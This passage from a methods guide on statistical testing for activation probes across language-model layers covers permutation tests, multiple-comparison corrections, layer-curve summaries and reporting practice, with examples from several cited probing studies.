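This guarantee makes the correction stricter than necessary when layers are correlated. In the 1,000-answer example, the stratified score for approval among the 500 correct answers has a standard error of 0.043. A single test at the 5% level would require a score of about 0.57. Bonferroni over 33 layers raises this to 0.63, which is almost exactly right if the errors are independent across layers. If their correlation is 0.9, a threshold of about 0.60 would keep the false-positive rate at 5%, and Bonferroni's threshold lowers it to below 1%. A best score of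 0.61 would then fail the Bonferroni test even though chance would rarely produce it.

The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same guarantee. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 / m for m tests, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four layers have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. With Bonferroni, the threshold is 0.0125 for every layer, so only the first result is significant. With Holm, 0.015 is also significant because its threshold is 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017, and the procedure stops at 0.03, which exceeds 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.

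Holm can therefore find more layers significant than Bonferroni can, but it has no advantage for a researcher who only wants to know whether *any* layer has a signal, because both methods use the same threshold for the smallest p-value.

### The max-statistic permutation test

A max-statistic permutation test compares the best observed layer with the best layer found after shuffling the labels. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes a test of this kind for probes that look for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training. The steps are:

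1. Score every layer with the real labels and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Retrain and rescore the probe at every layer, repeating any tuning, and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times.
5. Count the shuffles whose highest score is at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

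Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between them, so the test adjusts for it. If all 33 layers gave identical results, the best of 33 would equal the score of any one layer, and the test would apply no penalty for the search. The two 1s in the formula count the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero.

Here is an example with invented stratified scores and nine shuffles, far fewer than a real test needs.

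| Layer | Real labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Best | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

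The real best score is 0.61, at layer 16. None of layer 16's nine shuffled scores reaches 0.61, so testing that layer alone would give p = 1/10. But the best score in shuffle 3 is 0.62, at layer 20, so the corrected p is 2/10. We can also compare the other layers' real scores with the bottom row. Layer 20 scored 0.58, and the best score is at least that high in two of the nine shuffles, so its corrected p is 3/10.

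Retraining the probe after each shuffle matters because part of the chance variation comes from training. In Braun's simulations, a test that resampled the examples but kept the trained probe fixed had a false-positive rate of up to 8.7%, compared with 2.0–2.5% for shuffling and retraining.

Retraining thousands of probes can be slow, but Braun avoids most of that time by using ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so the researcher can calculate it once and reuse it for every shuffle, which isn't possible with logistic regression. In a test with 2,000 examples, calculating the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds, while retraining for every shuffle would have taken about 1.9 hours.

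If some layers have much noisier scores than others, most of the shuffled maxima will come from those layers, making real signals in other layers harder to detect. The researcher can prevent this by dividing each layer's distance from chance by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

### What to shuffle when two concepts are correlated

Shuffling approval labels across all 1,000 answers would test the wrong hypothesis, because it breaks the link between approval and correctness as well as the link between approval and the activations. If a model represented only correctness, an approval probe would still have an AUROC of 0.90 on the real labels and near 0.5 on the shuffled ones. The test would be significant even though the model has no separate information about approval.

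The researcher should instead shuffle approval separately among the 500 correct answers and the 500 incorrect ones. After each shuffle, 450 correct answers and 50 incorrect ones still have the label "approved". A probe that detects only correctness therefore scores 0.90 for approval on every shuffle, the same as its real score. To test for information about correctness beyond approval, the researcher shuffles correctness separately within the approved and unapproved groups.

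Like stratifying, shuffling within groups doesn't control for other differences, such as answer length. The researcher could form smaller groups by correctness and length together, but only groups with both approved and unapproved answers would contribute to the test.

The shuffle also has to account for which units in the data are independent. This mattered a lot in the study of demographic geometry in Mistral-7B. If each user rated 20 answers and the researcher wants to generalise to new users, treating the 20 ratings as independent could make the p-value far too small.

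When the claim is that two directions differ, a permutation test is no substitute for the split-half check.

### How many layers 200 shuffles can support

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B responds to requests with a mild conflict of values, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification or otherwise failed to engage on 42 of 100 requests and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali tested whether a probe at the last prompt token could predict which the model would do, at every fourth layer from 0 to 76.

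At each of these 20 layers, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the probe's penalty. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. Under Bonferroni at the 5% level, this can support at most

0.05 × 201 = 10.05

or ten layers. With 20 layers the threshold is 0.0025, so no result could pass, however strong the signal. Holm fails too, because it starts from the same threshold. Twenty layers need at least 399 shuffles, and all 80 layers of the model would need 1,599.

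The max-statistic test doesn't have this problem. If the best layer with the real labels scores higher than the best layer in each of the 200 shuffles, the corrected p-value is 1/201, however many layers were tested. The researcher could reuse the existing results if every layer received the same shuffled labels in each shuffle.

The main result hardly depends on the correction. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of response) was 0.866. Its standard error under chance is roughly 0.05, so the score is about seven standard errors above 0.5. The correction matters more for identifying the layer where the signal begins. Every layer from 4 onwards scored significantly above its own shuffled scores before correction, but only those from 16 onwards scored above all 200 shuffles.

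Chance is also a weak comparison here. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written the responses, and that probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and both models can represent that. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap of about 0.15 is only around 2.6 standard errors, and the larger model's score also benefited from a search over 20 layers.

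Steering provides separate evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior. Subtracting it at layer 40 reduced the rate of such responses from 40% to 0%, and adding it raised the rate to 86%.

### When selection works against the claim

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect questions that a model can't answer. These questions lacked necessary information, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or had no known answer. They also studied conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece, so that it becomes answerable only after several turns.

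The study applies a Bonferroni correction for 49 layers to its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 for whether a conversation is already answerable after one turn. It reports p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³, far below the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 49 ≈ 0.001. The p-value appears to be calculated for equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable conversations. But only 21% of the conversations become answerable before their final turn, so at most about 89 of the 423 can be answerable after one. With 89, the AUROC is still 5.4 standard errors above chance, which easily meets the corrected threshold. It would miss the threshold only if fewer than about 25 conversations were answerable after one turn.

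Kamiński and colleagues also argue that choosing the best layer can't have caused the weak transfer they found. They trained a probe on all but one kind of question, tested it on the remaining kind, and reported the layer with the highest test score. Their argument is sound for that test, because choosing the layer this way can only make transfer look stronger.

It doesn't extend to the study's comparison of different reasons for unanswerability, which used layers chosen by performance within each dataset. The conclusion there changed with the rule for choosing the layer:

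| Result | Layer rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets count as separate under a rule fixed in advance | one layer for all four datasets | 4 of 6 |
| | each training dataset's own best layer | 6 of 6 |
| Probes for questions with no known answer transfer poorly to maths (AUROC of 0.65 or less) | one layer chosen on four datasets | 3 of 6 |
| | one layer chosen on six datasets | 5 of 6 |

The probes' average score within datasets was between 0.94 and 0.98, so small differences determined which layer scored highest. Adding two datasets moved the common layer in Qwen3.5-9B from 20 to 29. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that it remains unresolved whether models separately represent questions with no known answer. Correcting for testing 49 layers could not have settled this, because the differences between layers are real.

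### Fixing one number in advance

A researcher who chooses a single summary of the layer curve before seeing the curve runs only one test, so no correction over layers is necessary. Braun uses a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies at all layers, with weights that add to zero. With four layers, for example, weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a positive sum if accuracy rises steadily with depth.

A more obvious summary is the highest accuracy at any layer minus the accuracy of a control classifier that uses surface features of the text. Braun found that this summary's false-positive rate depended on the size of the control. In simulations with no real signal, the rate was 3% with 96 control features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. Adding features makes the control's weight estimates less precise and lowers its accuracy, so the probe looks better by comparison. The weighted sum avoids this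 problem because its weights add to zero, so subtracting the same control score at every layer doesn't change it.

A fixed summary of the layer curve can also build in a wrong assumption. If surface differences between two sets of text become easier to decode with depth, a summary that gives later layers more weight will detect that increase. In Braun's simulations, the false-positive rate reached 28% when these differences grew by 25% over the model's depth, and 72% when they grew by 50%. Braun therefore subtracts a baseline curve computed from two groups of texts that the model should not have seen and that differ on the surface by a similar amount. This brought both rates down to 5%.

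The baseline added its own noise on real models. Braun ran four tests on models whose training data deliberately included benchmark questions, and one gave p = 0.0075, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. But when Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline, p rose to 0.0745. Neither correcting for the number of layers nor fixing a single summary in advance would have accounted for that uncertainty.

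A fixed summary can also miss a real signal with an unexpected shape. The weights −3, −1, 1 and 3 give zero for scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, although the two middle layers score higher than the others.

### Neighbouring layers are not independent observations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in five parts of a citation: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). To test whether AUROC rises or falls with depth, they computed its Spearman (rank) correlation with layer number for each part. The correlation ranged from −0.52 for the year to 0.76 for the DOI.

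The reported p-values match a calculation that treats 32 layers as independent observations. But an error that raises the score at layer 30 will probably raise it at layer 32 too, so a smooth curve can drift up or down by chance over many layers. In the extreme case of a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus noise, a correlation of 0.6 between value and position is not unusual.

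The p-values depend heavily on how many independent observations the 32 layers are worth, which we don't know. The following table shows how the p-values would change if the layers were worth only eight.

| Part of citation | Correlation with layer | p with 32 independent layers | p with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 0.76 | 0.0000004 | 0.03 |
| Authors | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| Title | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
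| Venue | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Year | −0.52 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

A better method would be to resample the 50 research topics in the data, recompute all five curves each time, and see how much the correlations vary. This would avoid counting layers and, like the max-statistic test, would preserve the dependence between them.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the curves have different shapes by shuffling the names of the five parts across all the AUROCs. Each shuffled curve therefore mixes scores from different parts and is no longer smooth. Five smooth curves that drifted by chance could easily differ from each other more than the shuffled curves do, so the p-value below 0.0001 is weak evidence of different shapes.

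Their 95% intervals for the best layer are probably too narrow for a similar reason. The interval for the year contains only layer 2. If they had resampled the 32 layers, about 36% of the samples would have omitted layer 2, so the variation probably came only from the noise they added to break ties, which had a standard deviation of 0.001. The sampling error is probably larger. The test topics contain roughly 340 correct author lists, which suggests a standard error of about 0.01 for the AUROC on author lists. Even if 90% of the variance of that error is common to all layers, the part that affects the ranking of layers has a standard deviation of about 0.003.

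### Reading the shape of a curve

A curve that is flat at the ceiling, as on the easy task in the linear bias study, is weak evidence of how well each layer represents a concept. The study measured the distance between the two groups of activations in units of their spread. AUROC exceeds 0.997 once this distance reaches 4, but the distances ranged from about 8 to 40 across models and kinds of bias. Layers could differ just as much in this distance while the AUROC curve stayed flat. A harder test, such as the study's mixed data, is more informative.

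A narrow peak makes the result depend heavily on the choice of layer. When Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on a kind of question absent from training, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best score. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so an isolated spike is suspect until it appears again in new data. A narrow peak could still be real, since a model may convert information into a usable form at one depth and alter it soon afterwards.

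A broad plateau makes the exact choice of layer less important. In the value-conflict study, accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 at all 11 layers tested from layer 36 to layer 76. These results are not independent, however, because they all use the same 100 prompts. If the labels happen to match some irrelevant feature of those prompts, accuracy can be too high across the whole plateau.

When a curve is high from the earliest layers, the probe may be recognising words. Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on single questions to multi-turn conversations. Probes on the first one or two layers scored 0.77 to 0.85, while those on the middle and late layers of three of the four models scored only 0.20 to 0.55. A classifier trained on the conversations themselves, using only word frequencies, reached 0.91. In the fake-citation study, the AUROC for the year was already 0.83 at layer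 2 and fell to 0.79 by layer 62. The probe read the year's own tokens, so it may have learned that some years are wrong more often than others.

A single number, such as a correlation, can hide the shape of a layer curve. The curve for authors has a correlation of 0.60 with depth, but it starts high, falls to 0.892 at layer 8, rises to 0.935 at layer 46 and then declines. An average cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement would hide that they are nearly identical in early layers and nearly perpendicular in the middle ones.

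### Summaries other than the maximum

A researcher can choose a band of layers in advance, such as the middle third, and report the mean, median or minimum score across it. The table below compares these summaries for invented true scores in a band of 11 layers.

| True stratified scores | Maximum | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 at 3 layers, 0.50 at 8 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
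| 0.58 at all 11 layers | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.62 at 10 layers, 0.50 at 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The maximum suits the claim that some layer contains the information, but it needs a correction for searching across layers. The median supports a claim about most of the band and is insensitive to a narrow peak. The minimum supports the strongest claim, that every layer in the band contains the information, but a single weak layer can invalidate that claim.

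Selecting the lowest score across layers biases the reported minimum downward, so the minimum is a cautious estimate. To claim that every layer has a signal, a researcher can test each layer at the 5% level and require all of them to pass. This needs no further correction, because if the claim is false, at least one layer lacks the signal, and that layer has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The mean across layers has no upward bias from selection, but it is only slightly less noisy than a single layer's result. Averaging 11 layers with independent errors would lower the standard error from 0.043 to 0.013. Because the layers share the same test answers, their errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.9 the standard error falls only to 0.041. Adding test answers would lower it much more than adding layers.

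All of these summaries lose their advantage if the researcher chooses the band after seeing the curve. Reporting the minimum over layers 36 to 76 of the value-conflict study would fairly describe its plateau, but those limits come from the results.

### What to report

For two correlated concepts, a report that lets readers check the effect of layer choice should include:

- Every layer and token position that the researcher tried, including those left out of the final analysis, with the total number of combinations.
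- The stratified score for each concept, its overall AUROC, a text-only baseline and the shuffled-label results, all on the same axes, with one panel for each token position.
- Simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true scores at all layers at once.
- The rule for choosing the layer, the data it used, and when the researcher fixed it.
- The chosen layer's score on held-out data, next to the best score in the sweep.

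To compute simultaneous intervals, the researcher resamples independent units, such as questions or users, and rescores every layer. For each resample, they divide every layer's deviation from its original score by that layer's standard error and record the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these values replaces the ordinary interval's 1.96 as the multiplier for the standard error at every layer. For 33 layers, the multiplier is about 3.2 if the errors are independent and 2.5 if they have a correlation of 0.9. With a standard error of 0.043, the interval extends 0.08 on each side for one layer alone, but for the whole curve it extends 0.14 with independent errors or 0.11 with correlated ones.

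In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to plot a full layer curve, although they predict properties of vision models from their weights and don't probe activations. They plot the test accuracy of three methods at every layer on the same axes and mark the layer they selected for each method using validation data. Readers can see at once whether the selected layer is typical and whether one method is better across the whole curve.

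Kamiński and colleagues offer a useful way to document the selection rule. They committed each decision rule to version control before running the analysis, and they list the time of each commit beside the time of the first result. For their main rule on transfer, the commit came 12 minutes before the first result. They note that this record establishes the order of events but is not independent, because they kept it themselves.

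A caption for the 1,000-answer example might read: "Stratified AUROC for approval among correct answers, at 33 layers and two token positions (66 combinations). Cross-validation on the training data selected layer 18 at the end of the answer, where the held-out score was 0.57. The best score in the sweep was 0.60. A max-statistic test over all 66 combinations, using 2,000 shuffles of approval within correctness groups, gave p = 0.04." These numbers are invented, but a reader could judge the size of the search and the strength of the result from such a caption.

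### What a full curve cannot fix

If the labels are confounded, every point on the curve can be misleading. In the datasets that Kamiński and colleagues used for questions with no known answer, the answerable questions come from a different source than the others. Probes scored about 0.995 within one of these datasets, but a classifier based only on word frequencies scored 0.94. A full layer curve would make the result look very robust, even though the probe could be detecting the question's source at every layer. Better-matched questions or a control for wording would address this problem.

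Readers can also undo the benefit of a full curve by quoting only its peak. The abstract of the value-conflict study gives an accuracy of 0.87, the top of a plateau that starts at 0.83. The difference is small there. On a noisy stratified curve, however, a reader who picks the highest of 33 points introduces the same upward selection bias as a researcher who reports only that point. Simultaneous intervals protect against this if the reader quotes the interval along with the score. Readers are more likely to quote the held-out score instead if it appears in the abstract.
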